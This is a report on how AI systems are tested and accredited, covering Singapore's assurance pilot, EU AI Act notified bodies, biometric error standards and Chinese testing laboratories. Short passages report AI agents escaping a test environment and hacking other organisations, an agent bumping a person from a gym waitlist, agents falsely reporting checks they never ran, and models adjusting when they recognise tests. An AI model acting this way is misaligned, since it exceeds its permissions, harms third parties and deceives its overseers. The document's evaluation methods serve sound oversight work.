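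Official guidance understates how many prompts are needed to detect rare failures. In a guest article in the pilot report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that catching a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts for each type of risk. IMDA repeats the figure in its guide. But the chance of seeing at least one such failure in 10,000 prompts is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. For 99.99% confidence, a tester needs about 92,000 prompts, and even 95% takes about 30,000. The error does not undermine Mohiuddin's argument that blind testing on this scale is impractical and that testers should search for failures with simulated users and red teams. Testers then have to report the result differently, because the failure rate in a deliberate search does not estimate how often ordinary users will encounter failures.

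### Dangerous capabilities, safeguards and behaviour

Evaluators also test whether people could misuse the most capable general-purpose models to cause serious harm, whether the models' safeguards would prevent this, and whether the models deceive their users.

A triage test measures performance under ordinary conditions. Evaluators use a capability test to find the most that a model can do, so they give the model good tools, clear instructions and many attempts. Success shows that the model has the capability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a better set-up might have worked.

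To test cyber capabilities, the evaluator places the model in an isolated network of practice targets and measures how many it breaks into, or how far it gets through a longer exercise without help. Human professionals try the same targets for comparison. To test automated AI research, the evaluator gives the model tasks that an AI engineer might do, such as making a training program run faster or reproducing a published result. The evaluator then compares the model's scores with those of engineers given the same tasks and a set amount of time.

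Biological tests often start with questions written by specialists about planning laboratory work and diagnosing failed experiments. A high score shows knowledge, but not whether the model would help someone without training. To find out, evaluators can run a randomised trial in which some novices work with the model and others only with ordinary resources such as a search engine, all on a harmless task. Such trials need many participants. If 12 of 40 novices succeeded with the model and 6 of 40 without it, the difference would be 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 33, which is consistent with the model giving no help or a great deal of it.

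Capability tests of generative models can also be dangerous, a problem that laboratories testing scan readers do not have. The danger is greater with agents, which are models that carry out tasks through software with little supervision. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a repository of AI software, to complete a task. Anthropic, Meta and Google soon reported that their own agents had hacked other organisations, according to Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*.

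Safeguards include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. Testers act as hostile users and record how often prohibited requests get a harmful answer and how much skilled work it takes to get one. They should also count refusals of legitimate requests, because a model that refused everything would block all harmful requests but be useless. Testers need to report capability and safeguard results separately, because a developer may repair a weak filter in a day without removing the underlying capability. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, anyone can run it without the developer's filters.

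To test for deception, the evaluator sets up a task in which the facts are known and a false account would help the model reach its goal. For example, an agent might be asked to repair a program that it cannot fully fix. The evaluator compares the agent's report with the log of its actions to see, for instance, whether the agent reported passing a check that it never ran. A false report may be a mistake, so the evaluator repeats the task without the incentive to give a false account. If the false reports largely disappear, a mistake is a less likely explanation. The measurement does not depend on what the model "intended", which is harder to establish.

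*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmark scores, refusal rates and red-team results describe a model under controlled conditions, while its effects on people depend on who uses it, for what, and under whose supervision. It adds that models increasingly recognise tests and adjust to them. This is a strong objection to using such scores to show that a product does good, but a weaker one to findings about capability, since a model that has broken into a practice network has shown that it is able to do so.

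### Applications with an intended purpose

The colonoscopy summariser has a defined job and known users, so evaluators can again use much of the ordinary method. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) illustrates this with customer service. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, while a shop's chatbot built on it may invent a refund policy, which the evaluator can check against the shop's real one. If the chatbot can also take actions, it may pay the wrong refund or report a refund it never made, and the evaluator can check for this in the shop's accounts.

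The institute advises evaluators to test the finished application through the same route as its users, with the same tools, filters and stored conversations, but disconnected from live systems. Even if the underlying model ranks high on a public leaderboard, the application may fail when it has to work with an organisation's own documents. IMDA also recommends testing the application's components, because a chatbot may give the right answer after retrieving the wrong document, and an evaluator who looks only at answers will miss the fault.

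How an agent completes a task matters as much as the result. Chee reports that an agent asked to book a gym class in Australia found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. The agent might have passed a test that checked only whether it made a booking. IMDA's testing kit for agents, published in October 2026, covers which tools an agent used, what information it accessed and whether it stayed within its permissions. When an agent can legitimately complete a task in several ways, the Singapore AI Safety Institute prefers to check milestones, such as whether a file ended up correct, rather than the exact order of steps.

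Testing laboratories can use their existing test plans, version records, confidence intervals and independence rules to evaluate generative models, though each needs some adjustment. They do not have a closed specification, a stable test item or a full set of reference answers for this work.

The plan should still fix the pass mark in advance. IMDA agrees, but lets organisations lower the mark after the test if they can justify it, for instance because staff will catch the errors later. A third party would do better to report the result against the original mark and let the client argue for another. Version records must cover the model, its instructions and filters, the documents it searches and its randomness setting. A supplier may still alter the underlying model after the test. IMDA recommends repeating the tests after any significant change and rerunning a smaller set on a schedule.

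The confidence interval has to allow for the judge's errors and the variation between runs. The judge's independence matters too. In another guest article in the pilot report, Leigh Bates of PwC mentions a risk of bias when the judge and the application use models from the same family, although PwC had not seen this bias in its own assessments.

### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to see how testers handle such applications in practice. The pilot included 17 organisations that had deployed generative applications and 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 were from Singapore, and the rest were from eight other places. Some deployers chose their own testers, and the Foundation matched the others with testers. Each application had to be live or intended for release. The tester had to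 be a different organisation from the builder and the deployer, and had to test the application itself, not only the model inside it or the company's procedures. Testing took place in March and April 2025, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot*.

Deployers worried most about inaccurate or incomplete output, which the AI Verify Foundation counts as a risk for 15 of the 17 applications. Unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use came next, each a risk for nine. Some metrics were familiar, such as the impact ratios that Fairly, a Canadian firm, computed for sex, race and the two combined when it tested a program that screens job candidates. New York City requires the same groupings. Other metrics suited chatbots better, such as the share of questions refused by Changi Airport's virtual assistant that it should have answered.

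The testing firm Softserve evaluated Changi General Hospital's program for summarising medical reports and recommending follow-up. It first compared the program's final output with a specialist's answer, then added two checks inside the program. One compared the facts the model had extracted with the specialist's list. The other ran those facts through the medical guideline's decision tree to find the correct recommendation. If the output is wrong, these checks help to show whether the model misread the medical report or misapplied the guideline. Both checks were ordinary scripts, so neither needed a language model as judge. Across the pilot's 17 applications, most testers used such judges, and most also used human reviewers. One method was used for 13 applications and the other for 14, but the pilot report's text and table disagree about which.

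Test data was the most common problem, affecting 13 of the 17 applications. Changi General had old patient records, but specialists had to annotate some of them again before a program could use them. Five applications had problems with confidentiality and security, five with slow or limited technical access, and three with results that changed from run to run. Participants also struggled to define a good answer. Older models mostly produce numbers or categories, which are easy to mark, but few organisations had ever defined an acceptable summary. Working this out left little time for testing. Most testers ran only a few hundred cases, and many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks.

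The pilot is good evidence of how firms test, but it cannot show whether their verdicts were right. IMDA and the Foundation did not ask for the results, so nobody could compare them. Sixteen of the applications were already in use, some by a limited group, so their tests came after the decision to deploy. Participants asked for standards under which two testers would reach the same result on the same system.

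### What followed the pilot

The OECD reports that a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened on 7 July 2025. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total seems to include the pilot's 17, since the Foundation lists 13 new cases and Roy Choudhury's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) starts its count in February 2025. Changi General returned with a chatbot that junior doctors can ask about diagnosis, treatment and doses. Other new cases included an accounting program that uses agents and a chatbot that offers children emotional support.

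In April 2026, Singapore also put forward an international standard for this kind of testing, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers benchmarking and red teaming. IMDA and EnterpriseSG call it the first international standard of its kind in *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), although it was still a draft.

Pilot participants had asked for accreditation too, and on 18 May 2026 Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced a programme to accredit testing firms. The first five, named on 14 October, were AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan, all of which had taken part in the pilot. Applicants pay no fee, and accreditation lasts 12 months. The criteria in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, published before the launch, cover technical competence, track record, finances, capacity and a commitment to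 doing business in Singapore. They do not include impartiality, which is part of ISO's definition of accreditation. The omission matters because the Foundation also introduces accredited firms to customers, and because Resaro is one of its premier members, which IMDA has said set the strategic direction of AI Verify. The Foundation does state clearly that a test covers only the agreed risks at the time of testing, not later updates, and that the buyer remains responsible for accepting any remaining risk.

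## Accredited product testing in the European Union

In Singapore, a company chooses whether to commission a test, and its customers decide whether they can accept the remaining risk. The European Union's AI Act restricts these choices by requiring the provider of a high-risk AI system (the company that puts it on the market under its own name) to show that the system meets a list of legal requirements before selling it in the EU. For some systems, the provider cannot do this alone and must use an outside assessor called a notified body. The Act borrows this arrangement from EU laws on toys, lifts and medical devices, under which private assessors examine the riskier products and the state supervises the assessors.

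### The case for regulating AI as a product

A hospital can test a triage tool on its own notes, but it can't see how the vendor gathered the training data or how it responds when a nurse reports a dangerous mistake. The hospital could ask, but a small hospital has little leverage over a large vendor. Under product law, an assessor with legal powers asks instead. Legislators also publish the requirements in advance and apply them to every seller, so a vendor that pays for careful testing doesn't lose the contract to a cheaper vendor that skipped it.

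A notified body can look further into a system than an assessor who depends on the provider's goodwill, because it can refuse a certificate, and a provider that needs one can't sell its system without it. Testers in Singapore's pilot who got slow or limited technical access had no way to insist on more.

After a product is sold, liability law helps enforce the safety requirements. A new EU directive on defective products covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured patient shows that a product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that injury, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) warns that the CE marking does not protect a company against product liability, and that passing an assessment often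 does not show that a system meets every safety requirement. All four authors work for DAkkS, the German accreditation body.

Buyers already know the CE marking from toys and kettles. A provider puts it on a product to declare that the product meets EU law. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the letters. A hospital should look for the number, because a system that only its maker has examined carries the same letters.

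This case for product law assumes that the requirements are definite enough to test. The EU relies on harmonised standards to turn phrases such as Article 15's "appropriate" accuracy into procedures and limits. These are European standards that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows one, its system is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. Without harmonised standards, two notified bodies could set quite different requirements for the same triage tool.

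### Which systems need an outside assessor

The provider starts from the system's intended purpose. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, among them hiring, education, law enforcement and the triage of emergency patients. Systems that do not materially influence a decision, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, are exempt. A system also counts as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that existing EU law requires a third party to assess before sale. Most software that helps doctors diagnose disease is in this second group.

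| System | Who assesses it | Procedure | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | Annex VI or Annex VII | 2 December 2027 |
| The same biometric systems, if standards are missing or the provider applies them only in part | A notified body | Annex VII | 2 December 2027 |
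| Other uses in Annex III, such as hiring | The provider | Annex VI | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices, toys, lifts and other products in Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product's own law names | That law's procedure, with added checks from Annex VII | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery, vehicles, aircraft and other products in Section B of Annex I | Whoever the product's own law names | That law's procedure alone | 2 August 2028 for machinery; no common date for the rest |
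| AI outside all these groups | Nobody | None | |

Annex VI is a self-assessment procedure, which ISO calls a first-party assessment. The provider checks that its quality management system, the set of procedures by which it designs, tests and corrects its products, meets the Act. It also compares the technical documentation with the requirements, confirms that its engineers worked as the documents describe, and signs a declaration. Jacobs and colleagues note that Annex VI has no equivalent of the later surveillance in Annex VII. A hiring tool can therefore carry the CE marking without ever being examined by an outsider. New York City requires much less of hiring tools than the EU does, but it requires an independent auditor.

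Under Annex VII, a notified body first audits the provider's quality management system. It then examines the AI system's technical documentation and can ask for the training and test data. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the assessors, they can run their own. They can also demand access to the trained model, including its parameters, but only after exhausting every other reasonable way of checking it. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. After issuing a certificate, the notified body continues its audits and may test the system again. A certificate for a biometric system lasts at most four years, and a substantial modification of the system requires a new assessment.

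As an exception, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place for biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use.

The hospital's products fall in different rows. The triage tool belongs to two groups because Annex III lists emergency triage and medical-device law covers the software. Legislators decided in July 2026 that providers in such cases must follow the medical-device procedure. The same procedure applies to the embolism program. The general-purpose chatbot has no high-risk purpose unless its maker offers it for one. A separate chapter of the Act covers the model inside the chatbot, with a voluntary code of practice and no notified bodies.

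### AI inside medical devices, lifts and toys

EU legislators wanted to spare manufacturers of Section A products a second assessment, so the AI requirements are assessed as part of the procedure the product already undergoes. Most product laws take their procedures from a common set of eight modules, labelled A to H. In module B, a notified body examines the design of a product, and in module C, which always follows B, the manufacturer makes sure that production matches that design. In module H, the notified body approves the manufacturer's quality system and does not have to examine each design. A variant, H1, adds a design examination. Medical devices have their own procedures.

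Jacobs and colleagues matched each of these procedures to the products that may use it. Annex VII resembles module H1, but they found H1 only in the laws on lifts and cableways. Many manufacturers can choose modules such as B with C, in which nobody audits the quality system. That is reasonable for a lift brake, because carefully examining one brake reveals a lot about later brakes of the same type. It is less reasonable for software whose accuracy may decline as its users or their data change, because the outcome then depends on whether the manufacturer notices the decline and how it responds.

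Article 43(3), which governs these products, has had three versions. The original 2024 version added checks of the technical documentation to the sector's procedure, but no audit of the quality system. The Commission's 2025 proposal added the audit but dropped the documentation checks. Under module H, a notified body could then have approved the company without looking at the AI system. Jacobs and colleagues argued that both were necessary. Nine days before their article appeared, the European Parliament and the Council adopted a final text that requires the audit, the documentation checks and surveillance.

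This fixes the most serious fault they found in the procedures, but their objections to the risk classification still apply. Whether an AI component counts as high-risk depends on whether the product containing it already required third-party assessment. Legislators mostly set those requirements before anyone considered putting AI in the products, and adding AI does not change them. The worst case is custom-made medical devices, which, except for implants in the highest risk class, need no third-party assessment even when a failure could kill the patient. AI in such a device is therefore exempt from all of the AI Act's requirements, not just third-party assessment.

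Manufacturers of some high-risk products can also avoid third-party assessment. If the product's own law lets them do so by applying harmonised standards, they keep that option, provided they also apply standards covering all the Act's requirements for the AI. Jacobs and colleagues had discussed whether such products were high-risk, since their makers are not strictly required to use a third party, and concluded that they were. The amended article seems to support this conclusion, because it refers to the option for products that are already high-risk.

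### What the procedure demands of the assessor

The accreditation an assessor needs also depends on the module. The European co-operation for Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, names a preferred standard for each procedure, though its list is not binding. For Annex VII and most of the modules, it prefers ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, because the work covers both a company's procedures and a product's documentation.

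For module H the association often prefers ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certifiers of management systems. Accreditation to that standard alone shows that a body can audit a company, but not that it can judge a product. The association therefore adds clauses from the inspection standard, ISO/IEC 17020, which require auditors to know the product well enough to make professional judgements about it. As a result, a certifier of radio equipment and a certifier of face recognition may both assess AI under the same Act after meeting different accreditation requirements.

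The inspection standard alone is preferred in three cases, although inspectors accredited to it have not shown that they can assess a quality management system. Jacobs and colleagues argue that this apparent gap does no harm. Two of the cases concern procedures that do not require a third party, so the products are not high-risk. The third is the final inspection of lifts, which manufacturers can use only together with module H1. They conclude that the requirements on assessors suit the AI Act well. This is true of the required mix of auditing skills and product knowledge. But accreditation to these general standards does not show that an assessor understands machine learning, so the Act has to ensure that through its own conditions for designation.

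### How a body becomes notified

*Article 28* of the EU AI Act requires each member state to have at least one notifying authority to assess, designate and monitor these bodies. A company that wants to become a notified body applies to the authority of the country where it is established, and usually encloses a certificate from the national accreditation body. Jacobs and colleagues call accreditation the preferred way to prove competence, but an applicant may submit other evidence.

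The applicant also states which systems it wants to assess, and since July 2026 it has had to do so using the 22 codes in a new Annex XIV. Eleven stand for product laws, three for the biometric uses and eight for kinds of technology. To assess the triage tool, a body would need the codes for medical devices and for systems that process text. For the colonoscopy summariser, it would need the code for generative AI. Systems built as agents fall under a code for emerging technologies. The codes are an improvement on a general designation "for AI", because a body's experience with X-ray software is weak evidence that it can judge a language model.

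The authority then checks the conditions in Article 31. According to *Article 31 Requirements Relating to Notified Bodies*, by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, the body must have legal personality in a member state and be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It may not sell consultancy that could compromise its judgement. LNE both tested Median Technologies' cancer program and advised the company on preparing for certification, but it could hardly do both as a notified body for that product. Staff and subcontractors must keep what they learn confidential, according to Springlex's *Article 31 Requirements relating to notified bodies*. The competence rules, which the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces, require permanent access to enough technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant AI systems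 and data. A body may hire outside experts for particular tasks but must know enough itself to evaluate their work.

If the applicant passes, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states. Springlex's *Article 30 Notification procedure* requires the notice to specify the activities, the modules and the types of AI system. The Commission and the other states have two weeks to object if the applicant holds an accreditation certificate and two months if it relied on other evidence. The new notified body may start work only after that period.

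Notified bodies remain under supervision after they are designated. They report the certificates they issue, refuse, suspend or withdraw to their notifying authority, according to Springlex's *Article 45 Information obligations of notified bodies*. Article 37, as published on the website *EU AI Act*, obliges the Commission to investigate where there is reason to doubt a body's competence. Supervision matters to every member state because a certificate from a lax assessor in one allows a product to be sold in all of them.

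### The delay of 2026

The Act's high-risk rules were to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for products, but neither the standards nor the authorities were ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act on 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to its preamble, delays in preparing standards and setting up national assessment frameworks had made the burden on companies heavier than legislators expected. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on whether standards and other support were ready, but the final text sets fixed dates, according to the law firm bulletin *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (A&O Shearman, 2026). Fixed dates make it easier for companies to plan, but the rules will now start on time even if the standards are late again.

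The same Regulation made designation easier. A body that applies under both the AI Act and a product law, such as the one on medical devices, can submit one application and undergo one assessment if the product law has a procedure for this. One designation under the Act then covers all the product laws in Section A under which the body is already designated. In its position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, had welcomed a coordinated approach between member states because time was short.

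Existing notified bodies may also temporarily assess AI in the products they already handle, provided their earlier assessment covered the Act's conditions on independence, integrity and staff. A body notified before the AI Act existed may find it hard to show that anyone examined its knowledge of AI. The preamble describes the power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would expire about six months before the rules for products begin. The article itself gives no end date and only requires these bodies to apply for full designation by 28 January 2028. A body that has applied can probably continue while it waits for a decision, but the text on EUR-Lex does not settle the point.

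Legislators moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, so machinery law alone will govern AI in machines. The Commission must add requirements to that law that match the Act's, and these must apply by August 2028. By August 2027, it must also specify where other product laws already protect people well enough for parts of the Act not to apply. That decision will partly determine how much notified bodies still have to check under the Act.

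The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, has a new role. If a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs a third-party assessment, the Commission is responsible for that assessment before the system is sold. The rule excludes regulated products, so it mainly concerns biometric systems. The Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and the provider pays them directly.

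### Accredited, but notified?

The European Commission lists notified bodies in an online register called NANDO. Article 35 of the AI Act requires the Commission to give each body an identification number and keep the list up to date. A provider should check the register before paying for a certificate, because companies announce earlier steps toward notification in terms that are easy to mistake for notification itself.

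On 10 March 2026, the German testing company DEKRA (2026) announced that the Dutch accreditation council, RvA, had accredited it for remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. DEKRA said it was now authorised to assess such systems, and a trade press report, Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems*, repeated this. Two weeks later, BSI (2026), the British standards and certification company, announced a temporary accreditation from the same council for the same three uses. Only a designated body may carry out assessments under the Act, and neither company mentioned a notification. The announcements therefore show that two bodies had been accredited by the end of March 2026, but not that either had been notified. In an undated notice, another German testing company, TÜV SÜD, told customers that the procedures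 for designating notified bodies were still under way.

A body can't become notified in a country that has no notifying authority. Member states were due to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a survey of their progress, found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. In April 2026, Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Member State Transposition Status Tracker 2026* still listed 18 countries that were drafting laws, were consulting or had published no usable proposal. The tracker is unofficial and its count may be wrong. It includes the Netherlands among the 18, which would help to explain why accreditation there came before notification.

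### Biometrics before the AI Act

Laboratories were testing biometric AI systems, which recognise people by their faces, fingerprints or voices, to international standards long before the Act. These systems suit accredited testing because the laboratory knows who each volunteer is and can therefore usually tell whether a result is correct.

The ISO/IEC 19795 series sets out how to measure and report their errors. It distinguishes technology evaluations, which run stored images through the software, from scenario evaluations with volunteers in a mock-up and operational evaluations with real users on site. For a system that checks whether a person is who they claim to be, the main measures are the false match rate (FMR), the share of comparisons between different people that the software accepts, and the false non-match rate (FNMR), the share of comparisons of a person with themselves that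 it rejects. The laboratory also counts failures to acquire (FTA), when the device gets no usable image at all. For a single attempt, a user then experiences

false rejection rate = FTA + FNMR × (1 − FTA)

false acceptance rate = FMR × (1 − FTA)

A vendor might advertise a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 1.5% for a face scanner on the door of the hospital's drug store. If the camera also fails to get a usable picture 2% of the time, because of masks or poor light, the scanner rejects authorised staff on about 3.5% of attempts. An evaluator who reported only the software's errors would leave out more than half of these failures.

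Measuring very low error rates requires large tests. Under the "rule of 30", biometric testers need to observe at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. If the scanner wrongly accepts one stranger in 10,000, that takes about 300,000 independent comparisons. A laboratory that compares 500 volunteers with one another has 124,750 pairs and can expect about 12 false matches. These pairs provide less information than the same number of independent comparisons, because each face appears in 499 of them. A further part of the series, published in 2024, covers differences in error rates between demographic groups.

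ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers attempts to fool the sensor with an artefact such as a photograph or a mask. For each type of artefact, testers report the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), the share of attacks that the system mistakes for a genuine person. Suppose the drug-store scanner accepts none of 150 printed photographs, three of 150 videos on a screen and 30 of 150 silicone masks. The average over all attacks is 7.3%, but an intruder will choose the mask, which works 20% of the time. The standard therefore requires testers to report the worst result among artefacts of comparable difficulty. They must also report how often the system mistakes genuine users for attackers.

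Neither standard sets a pass mark. Buyers and certification schemes set their own. One such scheme is run by the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for secure log-in. Readers can learn how a laboratory worked from a letter stating that it tested a product to ISO/IEC 30107-3, but they still have to find the error rates and the list of attacks.

In the United States, the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program accredits laboratories for such tests under ISO/IEC 17025. The program, which is part of NIST, the federal standards institute, has accredited iBeta in Colorado, whose attack tests vendors often quote, and BixeLab in Australia. The accreditation is voluntary and covers measurement, and vendors can sell face scanners in most of the American market without it.

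These laboratories' experience applies only partly to the AI Act. Much of their work concerns systems like the door scanner, which confirm a claimed identity, and the Act excludes those from its biometric high-risk group. The group does include remote identification, where software picks a face out of a crowd and a false match becomes more likely as the list of people grows. ISO/IEC 19795 has measures for that task too. Emotion recognition is much harder to test, because testers can't be as certain of what a volunteer felt as of who the volunteer is, and human labellers may disagree about the same face. DEKRA and BSI are accredited for emotion recognition as well as the other two uses. Their assessors can audit how a provider chose and checked its labels, but they can't count errors nearly as confidently as a fingerprint laboratory can.

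### Too few assessors, and what they cost

Team-NB warned in October 2025 that a shortage of organisations to review AI devices could "massively hinder" the Act (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). Its members would profit from quicker designation, but they are also well placed to know how long it takes. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* likewise blames some member states for being slow to appoint authorities.

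Defenders of the system can point to medical devices. When the EU replaced its device rules with stricter ones, notified bodies had to qualify again. The number designated rose from 18 in 2020 to 42 in 2023, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), and by the end of 2025 the 41 bodies in the survey had issued 17,260 certificates under the new rules. Growth in certificates slowed in 2025 and notified bodies cut staff because they had less work, according to Eglovitch's *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (2026).

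The precedent also gives reason for concern. While those bodies were qualifying, the EU had to give makers of older devices until 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates, largely because there were too few assessors. The number of bodies also overstates capacity, since 33 of the 41 had issued fewer than 300 certificates each. The staff whom device assessors laid off in 2025 may have expertise in sterilisation or hip implants rather than machine learning. The Act requires AI experience, and notified bodies have to compete for people who have it with employers who can pay more.

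The Act needs few assessors, because biometrics is the only use in Annex III that ever requires a notified body. A shortage of notified bodies therefore cannot delay hiring or education software. But this software also goes without independent assessment, which was the main attraction of product law.

Late standards would make the shortage worse. A provider of biometric software may assess its own product only if it can apply harmonised standards in full. If those standards are missing in December 2027, all such providers will need a notified body at the same time, as will manufacturers who hoped to use standards to avoid third-party assessment. One standard, the revised quality model for AI systems, is due only a few months before that deadline. The Commission's 2025 proposal, available on the EU interparliamentary site IPEX, also promised guidelines on the competence and designation of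 assessors.

Cost is harder to judge because there is little experience yet with actual fees for certificates under the Act. Much of the expense is probably fixed. A start-up with one product has to build and document a quality management system much as a company with fifty does, and the audit doesn't shrink in proportion to sales. The Act requires assessors to take the size of small firms into account when setting fees. Small and medium-sized companies may also submit simplified documentation, which notified bodies must accept. In July 2026 legislators extended this option to small mid-caps, the EU's legal term for somewhat larger firms. Simplified documentation reduces the paperwork but not the cost of collecting a good test set or paying clinicians to label it.

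The transitional rules will spread the work over a longer period. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start, it can keep selling that model without a new assessment until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A vendor therefore has a reason to launch its triage tool before the rules start and then delay a major redesign, even one that would help the tool find more urgent patients.

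## State-organised testing in China, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan

Governments in East Asia do more of the third-party testing themselves than the European Union, which leaves most of it to private assessors. The state is most involved in China, where ministries set the measures and control many of the laboratories. South Korea and Taiwan rely on bodies close to a ministry. In Japan, public institutes mostly publish guidance that companies apply themselves.

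### The case for public capacity

Since 2023, Chinese manufacturers have sold "AI phones", "AI computers" and "AI glasses" without a shared way of grading them. The think tank CCID, quoted in Huanqiu's *两部门发文围绕六大部分系统布局,聚焦人工智能测量问题* (2026), complains that makers apply the label too freely and compete on specifications that have little to do with users' experience. The article lists three problems with measuring AI in general: it is unclear which parameters to measure, methods differ, and results are hard to trace to a common reference.

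A private laboratory has little reason to solve these problems for everyone. Collecting and labelling 10,000 emergency notes is expensive, and if the laboratory shares them, its competitors can sell the same test. A government can pay for the notes once and let every approved laboratory use them. A vendor could then show all its customers the same report, and a hospital could compare two triage tools directly. But a mistake in the notes or the metric would affect every report in the country. When laboratories use different methods, conflicting results can alert a buyer to a possible mistake.

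CCID has an interest in the matter because it belongs to the industry ministry and its group includes a testing centre that sells such work. But the government acted on the complaint on 30 April 2026, when the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) approved a reference framework for grading AI devices, as guidance rather than a binding standard.

### China's two recognitions for laboratories

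A Chinese laboratory can hold two kinds of recognition. The first is voluntary accreditation by CNAS, the national accreditation body, which confirms competence under ISO/IEC 17025. Its scope can be narrow. For one antenna test, CNAS's *ISO/IEC 17025 认可证书* (2024), a certificate for an electromagnetics laboratory at Tsinghua University, covers only frequencies from 0.8 to 18 GHz and antennas smaller than 0.6 metres. A useful certificate for an AI laboratory would be just as exact about the type of model, the metric and the test standard.

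The second is the CMA qualification, a government licence to issue test reports that serve as proof. Holders print the letters CMA on their reports. SAMR licenses laboratories set up by central government departments, and provincial regulators license the rest. About 53,000 bodies held the qualification at the end of 2024, according to a SAMR consultation paper of November 2025.

Since 1 June 2026, laboratories in China have been able to obtain the official qualification for inspection and testing bodies (资质认定) only for tests on an official list. SAMR's *市场监管总局关于对检验检测机构资质认定实施“一单一库”管理的公告* (2026) lists 11 fields, including food, medical devices, vehicle emissions and product quality, and sets up a library of accepted test standards. AI is not one of the fields. A test of an AI triage tool could probably fall under medical devices if the library holds a suitable standard. A test of a general-purpose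 chatbot would have to qualify as a product-quality inspection, which is less certain.

Laboratories may still run AI tests that are not on the list for clients, but may not put the CMA mark on the reports. Buyers should not demand the mark for such tests. Existing qualifications outside the list lapse when the laboratory's certificate expires. SAMR argued in its consultation paper that it should not ban new kinds of testing merely because they do not yet have mature standards. It also plans a "sandbox" for admitting standards that industry associations write for new fields. Three or more laboratories can jointly propose an addition to the library, and experts review proposals at least monthly.

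In September 2023, a laboratory of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) obtained both recognitions for testing industrial internet platforms, according to OpenGov Asia. The recognitions did not establish its competence to test language models, although it hoped to extend both to industrial language models. A customer therefore has to check the individual report.

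In May 2026, SAMR published a draft revision of the rules for the CMA mark and acknowledged that some laboratories invent data and issue false reports. The draft would require at least ten technical staff, which would exclude three-person firms, although ISO/IEC 17025 allows them to seek accreditation. It would also raise the maximum fine for working without a required qualification to 200,000 yuan, which is still a modest sum for a large laboratory.

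### What the Chinese institutes test

CAICT belongs to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its service catalogue, *产品服务导册* (2021), lists "trustworthy AI" assessments, grading of AI systems, registration tests for smart medical devices, and security checks for products that use face or voice recognition. The catalogue is old, and it gives no metrics or pass marks, so buyers cannot tell from it how demanding the tests are.

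More recent work focuses on language models and the systems around them. CAICT invited companies to register for a round of AI safety assessments in 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, and opened another for AI customer-service platforms. Its laboratory also certified the capabilities of a model made by the car website Autohome, according to CAICT's *CTTL issued the first LLM capability evaluation certificate for automotive service platform*. Participation is voluntary, but a certificate can help companies in dealings with officials, since CAICT also helps the industry ministry select industrial internet platforms for official recognition.

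The China Software Testing Center (CSTC) has both CNAS accreditation and the CMA qualification, and it researches methods for testing AI algorithms. It says it issues about 5,000 test reports a year, covering all kinds of software and hardware. Local governments are also adding testing capacity. In March 2026, Beijing opened a centre for testing data and AI security, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026).

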